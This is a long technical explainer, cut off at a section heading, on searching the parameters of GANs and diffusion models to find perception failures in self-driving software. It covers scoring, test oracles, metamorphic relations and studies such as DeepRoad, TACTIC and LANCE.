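# Generative image models and neural rendering as search spaces for perception failures

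## What does it mean to search a generator for perception failures?

Searching a generator for perception failures is a way to test software that interprets camera images, most often in self-driving cars. A generator is a learned model that turns parameters into an image. For example, given a photo of a street and the setting "heavy rain", it produces an image of the same street in heavy rain. Engineers feed such images to the software being tested, called the system under test, and check its output. A search program chooses new parameter values until the system makes a mistake. The set of parameter values the program may try is called the search space.

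Testers search generators for perception failures because dangerous situations are rare on the road but still have to be tested. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies and mentions two accidents as signs that current testing falls short. An Uber test car struck a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a truck against a bright sky. The Tesla case is a simple example of a perception failure, since the truck was an ordinary object in unusual light.

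### What the models output and how testers score it

Many driving systems have a perception module that identifies objects and road events, and separate modules that plan the path and operate the controls. End-to-end systems map sensor input directly to driving commands, so a perception error becomes visible only as bad driving.

The most common perception model in this field is a detector, which returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Testers compare each box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) explains that an object counts as detected if the IoU exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, and as missed otherwise. If a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a predicted box of the same size that sits 10 pixels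 too far left has an IoU of 0.6, so the pedestrian counts as detected. At 15 pixels the IoU is 0.45, and the pedestrian counts as missed even though the detector clearly responded to something there.

The usual score for a whole dataset is average precision. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision is the mean precision across levels of recall for one class, and mAP is the mean of those scores over all classes. The COCO benchmark also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. Pedestrian benchmarks have often plotted the miss rate against false positives per image instead.

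A search needs a single score for each image. A detector can return thousands of boxes per image, and a score computed from all of them barely changes when one box does. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) therefore keep only the five most confident detections.

Segmenters assign a class to every pixel. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) scores each class by TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels the model correctly labelled with that class, FP is the number it wrongly labelled with that class, and FN is the number of pixels of that class it missed. The average over classes is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). A distant pedestrian covers few pixels and barely affects mIoU, so Cityscapes adds a separate version of the score that evaluates individual road users.

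For an end-to-end driving model, the simplest score is steering error, the difference in degrees between the predicted angle and a reference angle. If the model drives in a simulator, testers can also count collisions and lane departures.

### Falsification

Falsification means searching for an input on which a system breaks a stated requirement. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn it into an optimisation problem by means of a cost function that measures how safe the system is and falls below a threshold exactly when the requirement fails. Applied to a generator, the problem has this form:

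$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \rho\big(f(G(x, \theta))\big)$$

Here x is the source scene, θ the parameters, Θ the search space, G the generator and f the system under test. The safety margin ρ is negative when the output breaks the requirement. Any θ with a negative margin is a counterexample, so the search can stop there without reaching the true minimum.

Suppose a detector must find a pedestrian 30 m ahead, which a car at 50 km/h covers in just over two seconds. The tester has a clear daytime photo and a generator with four parameters: rain, time of day, clothing colour and camera offset (how far the camera moves to one side). The detector must output a pedestrian box with a confidence of at least 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. A simple margin is the highest confidence among pedestrian boxes that meet the IoU threshold, minus 0.5. If no box meets it,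 the margin is −0.5.

In a made-up example, the detector's confidence on the original photo is 0.90, so the margin is 0.40. At dusk the margin drops to 0.20, and at dusk in moderate rain to 0.06. The detector still passes, but the search program can use the shrinking margin to choose what to try next, which it couldn't do if it only saw a "pass". A dark coat then lowers the confidence to 0.42 and the margin to −0.08, so the search has found a counterexample. Testing every combination instead would take 10,000 images of one scene, even with only ten values for each parameter.

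Physical tests give some reason to take the clothing parameter seriously. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a study suggesting that clothes that make people stand out to drivers may make them invisible to automatic braking. Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that in runs at 25 mph, a Honda CR-V hit the dummy 84% of the time and a Mazda CX-5 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for a dummy in reflective clothing. The study tested whole braking systems, so it does not show which component failed.

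Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification from two harder tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur. Both of these tasks require a probability for each disturbance, which here means each combination of rain, hour, coat and camera position. The counterexample above shows that the detector can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat on a wet evening, but not how often it does. If the search finds no failures, confidence in the detector grows with the number of samples, but proving that no failure exists could require a prohibitively large or even infinite number.

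### Why search the parameters of a generator

Earlier work mostly searched over pixel values, looking for changes to a photo that are too faint for a person to notice but that alter a classifier's output. Weissl and colleagues object that such perturbations rarely correspond to realistic failures. The search space is also large, since even a small colour image of 160 by 320 pixels has 153,600 values to adjust, compared with four parameters in the pedestrian example.

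*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) searches over the inputs of a generator G(x, a) instead of over pixels, where each entry of a is one visible attribute. On photos of faces, it adjusts attributes such as eyeglasses and age until a gender classifier changes its prediction. The results look natural because the search can only reach images that the generator can produce. The attacks became more effective as the number of adjustable attributes rose, so a search over only a few attributes misses some failures. *SADA* (2018) applies the same idea to camera viewpoint and weather, and focuses more on which parameter values cause failures than on single fooling images. That seems more useful to an engineer, who can address a failure such as "dark coats at dusk" but can do very little about a pattern of noise.

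Game-engine simulators have always had named parameters. For example, *From Failure to Alignment* describes simulated pedestrian tests that change one factor while holding the others fixed.

The failures in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) fell into groups that a developer can recognise: small pedestrians (children), poor contrast or clutter, and fog. The weakness of these simulators is their images. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024), Baresi, Hu and colleagues point to the gap in fidelity between virtual and real scenes and to the small set of built-in conditions. Adding a condition takes expert work, and the simulators leave uncovered much of a car's operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker declares it fit to drive.

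Real photos have no such gap, but the ones needed for testing are scarce. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares detection in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness, and finds it least stable at night, when the models detected a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses. But photos taken in different weather usually show different streets and people, so it is hard to attribute a miss to the weather alone. A generator can, in principle, keep the street and the pedestrian the same and change only the light.

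Four families of generator serve this purpose:

- GANs (generative adversarial networks) train one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones; testers use them mainly to change the weather.
- Diffusion models remove noise step by step until an image appears, and text or other conditioning (extra input that steers a generator) guides the result.
- Radiance fields and Gaussian splats rebuild a recorded drive as a 3D scene and render novel views, from camera positions that the recording did not contain.
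- Video world models generate future video of a scene in response to chosen actions, such as braking.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID, one of two scores for generated images that recur in this work. A trained classifier computes features for a set of real images and a set of generated ones. If the features of the two sets have means m₁ and m₂ and covariances C₁ and C₂, the FID is ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½). A low FID means that the two sets have similar feature statistics, but it does not evaluate individual images.

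LPIPS, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), measures how different two images look, with higher values for larger differences. It takes the weighted squared differences between the images' neural-network features, averages them over positions and sums them over layers. The weights come from human judgements of which images look alike.

### Who decides that an output is wrong

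Neither score shows whether the detector's answer was right. Judging that requires a test oracle, a rule that decides whether the system's output on a test is wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the difficulty of finding such a rule as a bottleneck for automated testing, because programs can produce thousands of inputs but a person may still have to check every output. Generated images make this problem worse because nobody has labelled them.

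One way to label a generated image is to reuse the label from the original photo. For example, if the photo comes with a box around a pedestrian, the tester assumes that the box is still correct after the generator adds rain. This property, called label preservation, fails if the generator moves or removes the pedestrian.

The other answer is a metamorphic relation, a stated link between the outputs on two related inputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, explain it with the sine function. A tester who does not know the sine of some number can still check that sin(−i) = −sin(i), and a program that breaks this rule has a bug. For a driving model DNN, an image i and a change of weather τ, their relation is

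$$DNN(\tau(i)) = DNN(i)$$

so the steering angle should be the same in sun and in rain. Taken literally this is too strict, since a small change of angle may be harmless. Zhang and colleagues therefore count only differences above a tolerance, and the choice matters a good deal: for one model on rainy images, the count fell from 710 to 71 as the tolerance went from 10° to 40°. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) reports the same trouble with detectors, where slight drift in the boxes would set off many false alarms.

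Some relations require the output to change. Moving the camera sideways shifts the pedestrian within the image, so the detector's box should shift too. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the rule that a car should slow down when day turns into night. If testers cannot say how the right answer changes, they may have to drop the condition. Baresi and colleagues, for example, left out the change from sun to snow because a slippery road may call for a different steering angle.

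A metamorphic relation is only a partial oracle. If the detector misses the pedestrian in both the sunny photo and the rainy one, the outputs agree and the test passes. A known label would catch that error, so the label is the better choice here wherever the tester can trust it.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the tester could also take a real photo of the same pedestrian, in the same coat and rain. Comparing the detector's result on that photo with its result on the generated image gives four cases.

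| | Detector misses the pedestrian in the real photo | Detector finds the pedestrian in the real photo |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the pedestrian in the generated image | Real weakness found | Spurious failure |
| Detector finds the pedestrian in the generated image | Real weakness hidden by the generator | True pass |

The search aims to find real weaknesses, such as a detector that fails on a generated image of a person in a dark coat at dusk and would also fail on the street. In a true pass, the detector handles both the generated image and the real scene, for example in light rain at noon.

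A spurious failure is caused by the test itself. At the heaviest rain setting, the generator might smear the pedestrian's legs into the wet road, an artefact no real camera would record, and the detector might then miss a pedestrian it would have found in real rain. DeepTest, an earlier tool, imitated rain by drawing lines over the photo. Zhang and colleagues argued that such images make it difficult to tell whether the driving model or the testing technique is at fault. A search can make the problem worse because it moves toward settings that lower the detector's margin, even when the generator renders those settings badly.

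The generator can also hide a weakness in the detector. If the generator's training images contained few reflective jackets at night, it may render the reflective strips as dull grey cloth. The detector then finds the pedestrian easily and the tester records a pass, even though the same detector might miss a pedestrian wearing a real jacket lit by headlights.

The matching real photo rarely exists, so the tester knows the result on the generated image (the row of the table) but has to argue for the result on the real photo (the column). An engineer can inspect a reported failure and discard it if the image is bad, but nothing in the log distinguishes a wrongly passed test from any other pass.

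## How do GANs change the weather in a road image, and what did testing with them find?

The two networks in a GAN have opposite training objectives. The generator G turns an input, such as a list of random numbers z, into an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a real photo. Training alternates between the two, adjusting D to raise the value of the following expression and G to lower it:

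$$\min_G \max_D \; E_x[\log D(x)] + E_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when D scores real photos near 1, and the second is high when D scores generated images near 0. G affects only the second term, and can lower it only by producing images that D scores as real. The GAN learns what rain looks like from a collection of rainy photos, so nobody has to define it.

A generator that changes the weather in a photo has to start from that photo instead of from random numbers. A GAN called pix2pix learns to do this from pairs of photos that show the same scene before and after the change. Few such pairs exist for weather, so testers use unpaired translation, which needs only a set of sunny photos and a set of rainy photos, not necessarily of the same places.

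### Translation without pairs

A discriminator whose only real examples are rainy photos can test whether an output looks rainy, but not whether it shows the same street as the input. Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, point out that infinitely many ways of matching sunny images to rainy ones are consistent with the same two sets of photos. The training method needs a further assumption to choose between them.

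CycleGAN assumes cycle consistency. It trains one generator from sun to rain and another from rain to sun, and penalises any difference between a photo and its copy after a round trip through both. UNIT, the method of Liu and colleagues, makes a stronger assumption, that a sunny and a rainy photo of the same scene correspond to one shared latent vector. In their example the vector records roughly that there is a car in front and trees behind, and a separate generator for each kind of weather determines how green the trees are. For a sunny photo x₁, training goes through these steps:

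1. The sunny encoder E₁ turns x₁ into a latent vector, and the training program adds random noise to give z₁.
2. The sunny generator G₁ turns z₁ back into an image, which should match x₁.
3. The rainy generator G₂ turns the same z₁ into a rainy image, and the discriminator D₂ scores it against real rainy photos.
4. The rainy encoder E₂ encodes that rainy image, and G₁ turns the result into a sunny image, which should again match x₁.

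Rainy photos go through the same steps in the other direction. The full objective adds up the three kinds of loss for both:

$$\min_{E_1,E_2,G_1,G_2}\;\max_{D_1,D_2}\;\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}_i}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}_i}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CC}_i}\right)$$

The VAE term is the reconstruction loss from step 2, the GAN term is the adversarial loss from step 3, and the CC term is the cycle-consistency loss from step 4. The reconstruction and cycle losses measure absolute pixel differences, which have a default weight of 100, while the adversarial loss has a default weight of 10. The reconstruction and cycle losses also include a small penalty, with a weight of 0.1, that keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution. After training, a tester needs only two of the six networks, E₁ and G₂, because the rainy version of x₁ is G₂(E₁(x₁)).

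UNIT's two encoders also share the weights of their last layers, and its two generators share the weights of their first layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sharing weights alone does not give matching photos the same vector, so they also rely on adversarial training.

None of these losses guarantees that the generator preserves the content of the photo. Suppose the sunny-to-rainy generator mirrors every photo left to right while adding rain, and the reverse generator mirrors it back. The round trip returns the original exactly, so the cycle loss is zero. The mirrored images look like ordinary rainy roads, so the adversarial loss does not rise. But every left bend has become a right bend, and the correct steering angle has changed sign. These networks work mostly on small neighbourhoods of pixels, so they are unlikely to mirror a whole photo, but local swaps are easier. A generator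 could turn parked cars into bushes and bushes into parked cars, provided the reverse generator undid the swap. It could even delete a car and keep the cycle loss low by encoding the information needed to restore the car in faint pixel patterns.

Measuring such losses of content requires pairs of real images that show the same scene in both forms. Liu and colleagues had such pairs for satellite photos and street maps, so they could count how many translated pixels had the right colour, but testers rarely have them for weather.

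### From hand-made filters to DeepRoad

Before GANs, testers edited the photos by hand-written rules. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, used nine transformations, among them brightness, contrast, rotation, blur, and fog and rain composed from Adobe Photoshop filters. Their program stacked transformations on a photo and kept the combinations that activated new neurons in the driving model. They tested three steering models from a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company, and counted an error when

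$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 > \lambda\, MSE_{orig}$$

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's angle for photo i, θₜᵢ is the model's angle for the edited photo, and MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on unedited photos. The factor λ sets the tolerance. Tian and colleagues found thousands of errors. The mean squared error was 0.41 on the images that broke the rule and 0.035 on the originals, but much of that gap arises because the rule selects images with large errors.

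Zhang and colleagues also objected that DeepTest's fog had the same density at every distance, whereas real fog hides far objects more than near ones. They added that rain on a windscreen blurs the view, and that no simple filter could produce a snow-covered road. Their tool DeepRoad (2018) was the first to use a GAN for this kind of metamorphic testing. They trained UNIT on Udacity's sunny frames and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube, then used it to translate two recorded drives of 15,212 and 5,614 frames.

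Zhang and colleagues used only one video for each type of weather, 29 minutes long for snow and 69 minutes for rain. Their preprint lists the rain video as "Rain on a car roof 1 hour ASMR". A generator trained on a single rain video may reproduce that video's colours, camera characteristics and roadside along with the rain. The team also removed frames with moving wipers because they might have spoiled the generated images. That makes sense for training, but the test therefore cannot show whether a wiper crossing the view disrupts a steering model's output.

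The table gives the number of frames on which each model's angle changed by more than the stated bound after translation.

| Weather | Model | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
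| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepRoad can find thousands of inconsistencies and rank models by robustness. They note that Rwightman was the most stable of the three models, although it had placed below the other two in the competition. But consistency is a weak basis for a ranking, because a model that always steered straight ahead would have no inconsistencies.

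### Why does one model fail so completely?

Autumn's rain count is the same at all four bounds, so every time rain changed its steering angle by more than 10°, the change also exceeded 40°. If rain gradually made the road harder to read, Autumn should have produced at least some changes of 15° or 25°. Chauffeur's count fell by nine tenths from the lowest bound to the highest.

The errors are also oddly large. According to Tian and colleagues, the angles in the Udacity data run from −25° to +25°. The correct angle on a highway is usually close to zero, so a change of more than 40° would mostly put Autumn's output outside the range of its training data. This argument depends on the unit. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, adopted the same reading but found no explicit statement of the unit elsewhere.

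Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the image from one frame to the next, and feeds the result to a neural network. It therefore depends on the previous frame, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that it does badly because it uses no information from earlier frames. DeepRoad translates frames one at a time. If the generator draws the snow on a verge slightly differently in each frame, the flow contains movement unrelated to the car's motion.

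This kind of flicker is a plausible cause, though that is an inference, not a finding of the paper. The best evidence for it comes from Ul Haq and colleagues, who ran Autumn on the 5,614 real frames and measured a mean error of 0.034, or about 0.9° on the assumed scale. They then compared each model's errors on real drives with its errors on similar sunny drives from a simulator. The average errors differed by less than 2.5° in 95.6% of the matched pairs for Autumn, but in only 66.3% for Chauffeur. So Autumn handled artificial images better than Chauffeur when the video was continuous, but far worse when a GAN had translated each frame separately.

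But flicker alone should produce errors of many sizes, because the movement it adds is random. An error count that stays flat from 10° to 40° looks more like an output stuck at one extreme value. Drops that stay in place on a generated windscreen might cause that, as might a mistake in resizing the frames. Real rain might also disturb optical flow, in which case part of the weakness is genuine. The simulator comparison can't rule this out because it covered only sunny weather.

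A useful control would be to pass each sunny frame through the sunny encoder and then the sunny generator. If Autumn also failed on those frames, the translation would be causing the failures, not the rain. Until someone separates these causes, Autumn's two rows, which contain most of the inconsistencies in the table, are poor evidence about driving in bad weather.

### Input validation

The published version of DeepRoad added a second module, meant to run in the car and reject images unlike the steering model's training images. It passes each image through VGGNet, an image-recognition network, and extracts features that describe both content and texture. It reduces these features to three numbers and measures the distance to the nearest training images. With a threshold of 2.5, the module rejected 100% of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones.

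A car with this module would prompt its driver to take over in roughly one in five sunny frames. The rainy and snowy images came from YouTube and the sunny ones from Udacity's own recordings, so the distances behind the rain result may also partly reflect differences in camera and road.

Zhang and colleagues used only real images in this experiment. They could have used the same measurement to check whether DeepRoad's generated rain is close to real rain. This would have been useful because they had no objective measure of image quality and asked readers to judge the pictures themselves. They also concede that the generated images may be missing trees or cars, which could undermine the test.

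### Searching over weather styles

DeepRoad uses UNIT, which learns only one output for each input, as *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains. A tester gets one version of rain for each road image and has nothing to adjust, so DeepRoad does not search. UNIT's successor, MUNIT, splits the latent vector into a content part shared by both kinds of weather and a style part specific to one. It can therefore show the same street in many kinds of rain, one for each style vector.

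Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, made the style vectors their search space. Their tool, TACTIC, starts from a random style s, applies it to all 5,614 frames of the Udacity test drive and computes

$$F(s) = F_c(s) + \frac{F_d(s)}{1+F_d(s)}$$

F_d is the average change in steering angle over the whole drive. F_c is higher for styles that trigger new behaviour inside the steering model, which in the main experiments meant neuron values outside the range found on the training data. The program changes the style at random, keeps the new one if F rises, and stops after 100 attempts without improvement. Finding one bad style took about 15 hours.

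The same style applies to every frame, so the result is a kind of weather in which the model drives badly, not just a single image that it handles badly. But Li and colleagues note that one style vector may mix the light, the amount of rain and the pattern of clouds, so an engineer can't interpret it directly and has to look at the images to work out what went wrong.

The next table shows errors in rain for Dave-orig, a steering model based on a design by NVIDIA. Each method produced 22,456 images across four styles, and the error counts are averages over ten runs.

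| How the styles were chosen | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random styles | 1,485 | 45 | 0 |
| Random search for a high F | 3,634 | 188 | 0 |
| TACTIC's step-by-step search | 9,795 | 3,480 | 688 |

The step-by-step search clearly beats random choice. It is harder to tell whether the search finds bad weather or flawed images, since F_c favours whatever the steering model never saw in training, including artefacts.

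Li and colleagues also translated the drive into sunshine taken from other videos, which works as a rough control. Random sunshine styles gave about 1,300 errors over 10°, nearly as many as random rain, and more than twice as many errors over 20° as rain did. A change in appearance, or the translation itself, may therefore account for most of the errors in ordinary generated rain. Random daytime snow gave about 3,600 errors over 10°, so snow seems to cause additional errors. After the search, rain produced almost four times as many errors as sunshine. This suggests that some rain styles are much harder, though the generator may also render its most unusual rain badly.

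DeepRoad's method, retrained for the same comparison, produced 487 errors over 10° in rain on 5,614 frames, with 20 over 20° and none over 30°. Dave-orig doesn't use earlier frames either, so that alone cannot explain why Autumn did so badly.

In a survey, 34 students and practitioners compared real photos with generated ones. They did not judge the real photo more realistic in 44% of pairs for TACTIC and 41% for DeepRoad, but they did in 94% of pairs for DeepTest. The survey used only 20 images per method, and a generated image can look realistic even if the road's shape has changed.

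### When "same steering in any weather" is wrong

All these tests assume that the correct steering angle does not depend on the weather. That is a fair approximation for light rain on a marked road. Snow, however, can change the right path, for example when a driver follows the ruts of earlier cars or steers around a drift. If snow covers the lane markings completely, the best response may be to slow down or hand over control. Under DeepRoad's metamorphic relation, the steering angle on a snowy image should match the usual one, but DeepRoad's input validator would usually keep the system from steering on that image at all.

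Baresi and colleagues dropped the change from sun to snow for a similar reason. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, do add snow that partly hides the road, and they still require nearly the same output as without it.

The tolerance prevents some of these false alarms. A car with 2.8 m between its axles needs to turn its front wheels by only about 0.8° to follow a bend with a radius of 200 m. Slippery tyres change that angle somewhat, but by far less than the 10° tolerance. A change in grip alone is therefore unlikely to produce false alarms on ordinary highway bends, though a changed path or a missing lane still can.

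The same arithmetic shows that the bound is loose. If the angles refer to the front wheels, as Tian and colleagues define them, a 10° turn sends the car around a circle with a radius of about 16 m. On a highway, a model could leave its lane almost at once and still pass. When Ul Haq and colleagues let three steering models drive in a simulator, every large error on recorded frames led to a severe safety violation, but many violations came from small errors that added up over time. Counts of large steering changes are therefore likely to miss much bad driving, even where the relation holds.

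### What GANs are still used for

Newer tools often use diffusion models instead. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique generate their test images with Stable Diffusion XL and include DeepRoad only as a baseline for predicting crashes in a simulator. Their snow test caught 72% of crashes, against 22% for DeepRoad, but its false-alarm rate was more than twice as high. Its alarms were correct 66% of the time, against 15% for DeepRoad, but these two figures aren't comparable because the diffusion method was tested on 480 cases without a crash and DeepRoad on 3,901. At its 15% false-alarm rate, only about 19% of the diffusion method's alarms would have been correct on a set like DeepRoad's.

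GANs are still faster than diffusion models because they produce an image in one pass, while diffusion models usually need many. Speed matters when a driving model is steering in a simulator and needs a new frame several times a second. Baresi and colleagues, for example, train a CycleGAN to imitate a slower diffusion model.

GANs can also make simulator images look more realistic. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) uses them this way to test segmentation networks. The simulator labels every pixel, and these labels stay correct if the GAN preserves the content of the image.

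Most of these methods change only the camera image. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) note that tests like DeepRoad's do not directly apply to cars with several kinds of sensor, since the laser scanner would have to detect the same snow as the camera. They used a conventional simulator instead, which produces matching data for all sensors from one scene.

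## How can a text-guided diffusion model turn a real road photo into a test?

DeepRoad and TACTIC needed a separate collection of photos for every kind of weather. A text-guided diffusion model doesn't, because its developers have already trained it on a huge set of captioned images. A tester can type "dust storm" and get a picture of the road in conditions that nobody has filmed there. But the model can redraw anything in the picture, including the lane markings, so most of the work goes into preserving the parts that should stay the same.

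### Denoising and guidance

Training starts with damaged images. A program takes an image x₀, chooses a noise level t and mixes in random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The weight ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0 at the highest, where it is almost all noise. A network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and learns to predict the noise ε. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this for a few dozen steps. Starting from different random noise gives a different image for the same caption.

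Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that many testers use, works on a compressed copy of the image in which each cell represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels. This saves a lot of computing time, but a distant pedestrian may cover only two or three cells.

The caption alone steers the result rather weakly. At each step the program therefore runs the network twice, once with the text c and once with an empty text ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

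$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The factor w is the guidance scale. Suppose the network predicts 0.30 for one value without the text and 0.34 with it. A scale of 1 gives 0.34, and a scale of 10 gives 0.70. Higher scales make the image match the text more closely but also push it further from anything the network saw in training.

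### What each editing method keeps fixed

SDEdit adds noise to the photo up to some level and then denoises it from there, guided by a new text prompt. The level, or strength, runs from 0, which returns the photo unchanged, to 1, which keeps nothing of it. Noise hides small details first and large shapes last, so at a moderate strength the buildings and the outline of the road remain while textures change. This is a problem for road tests because a strength high enough to turn day into night may also erase small details such as lane markings and distant pedestrians.

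Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique used partial noising with a strength of only 0.2 and a guidance scale of 10. The snow test caught 72% of crashes, a test with a slightly different background caught 70%, and one with a narrower lane caught 69%. The choice of condition seems to have mattered little, perhaps because such a light edit mainly changes texture, whatever the prompt.

InstructPix2Pix takes a photo and an instruction such as "make it rainy". Its developers trained it on examples of an image, an instruction and the edited image, so it needs no mask. It has two guidance scales, one for the source photo x and one for the instruction c:

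$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x,\varnothing)-\varepsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big] + s_T\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(x,\varnothing)\big]$$

A high s_I keeps the photo's structure, and a high s_T makes the edit follow the instruction. Baresi and colleagues found that too much weight on the text damages the road in the image, while too much on the photo leaves the edit incomplete. Neither setting guarantees that any particular object stays in place.

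Inpainting can guarantee that the road stays exactly as it was in the photo. The tester supplies a mask that protects the road, and the model regenerates only the pixels outside it, guided by the text and the surroundings. The drawback is a visible seam, for example where a sunlit road meets a night landscape.

A refinement step can hide the seam by adding some noise to the inpainted picture and then denoising all of it, including the road. To preserve the layout, testers use ControlNet, an add-on network that feeds another image into a diffusion model without changing the model's weights. This image may be an edge map, a line drawing that a standard filter extracts from the original frame. It shows where the kerb runs but not how bright the asphalt is. Depth maps can serve the same purpose. *DriveCtrl* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to turn simulator video into realistic footage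 that keeps the simulator's labels, though more for training than for finding failures.

### One change at a time

An edit becomes a counterfactual test when it changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. If the classifier is right on the original and wrong on the edited image, the changed factor is the natural suspect. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated this for image classifiers:

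1. A captioning model describes the photo.
2. A language model changes one element of the caption. This may be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium, such as "photo" to "sculpture".
3. A filter discards captions in which the change affects the correct label.
4. Stable Diffusion redraws the photo to match the new caption.
5. The program compares the classifier's accuracy on the edited images with its accuracy on the originals.

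For step 4, the program first runs the denoising backwards from the real photo to find a noise image from which the diffusion model would reproduce it. A large guidance scale would pull the result away from the photo, so the program adjusts the "empty text" input at every step until the reconstruction fits. It also copies the network's attention maps, which link words to places in the image, from the original to the edited version.

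When LANCE changed the huskies in a photo of a dog sled into schnauzers, the classifier ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled, presumably because its training images rarely showed schnauzers pulling one. Across 15 difficult classes, LANCE's edits lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.9% to 74.0% and that of ViT-B, a transformer, from 85.4% to 79.0%. Changing the background had the largest effect.

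As a control, Prabhu and colleagues passed the photos through the same process without changing the caption. Both classifiers scored exactly as they had on the originals, so turning a photo into noise and back does no measurable harm. The control can't rule out flaws that appear only when the caption changes.

Wrong labels are a bigger worry. In a survey of 15 people, the original label was still plausible for 95% of the edited images. If ResNet-50 would normally classify about 80% of the other 5% correctly, wrong labels could explain up to four of the six percentage points of accuracy it lost. This upper limit is rough because the survey covered only 50 images, but label errors matter when the loss is this small.

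Diffusion models also tend to change more than the tester asked for. LANCE's edit from "woman" to "lifeguard" also changed the person's apparent gender. *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (2024), which edits objects while keeping their outlines, reports that changing a material to wood sometimes turned the object brown. Its editing method also worked poorly on people, which seriously limits its use in testing pedestrian detection.

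### A diffusion model inside a driving simulator

Baresi and colleagues edited frames from the Udacity driving simulator rather than real photos. The study's strength is that it compares three editing methods on the same driving models and tests those models while they steer a simulated car. At each step, the program edits the simulator's camera frame, the driving model computes a command from the edited frame, and the simulator moves the car according to that command.

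They began with 52 conditions, which included weather, seasons, times of day, landscapes, cities and countries. To rank these by difficulty, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, on the driving models' training data. It restores unfamiliar images badly, so its error measures how unusual a condition looks. Nine conditions went into the driving tests:

- familiar: sunny, summer and afternoon
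- intermediate: autumn, desert and winter
- unfamiliar: dust storm, forest and night

Winter is an odd choice for a study that excluded snow, since a text-guided model may well draw snow when the text mentions winter.

The three strategies were InstructPix2Pix (with an image scale of 2 and a text scale of 10), inpainting everything except the road, and inpainting followed by refinement at 50% noise with an edge map. The simulator supplied an exact road mask. A tester with real photos would need a segmentation network to produce the mask, and any error in the mask could let the model paint over part of the road.

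#### Checking that the road is still the same

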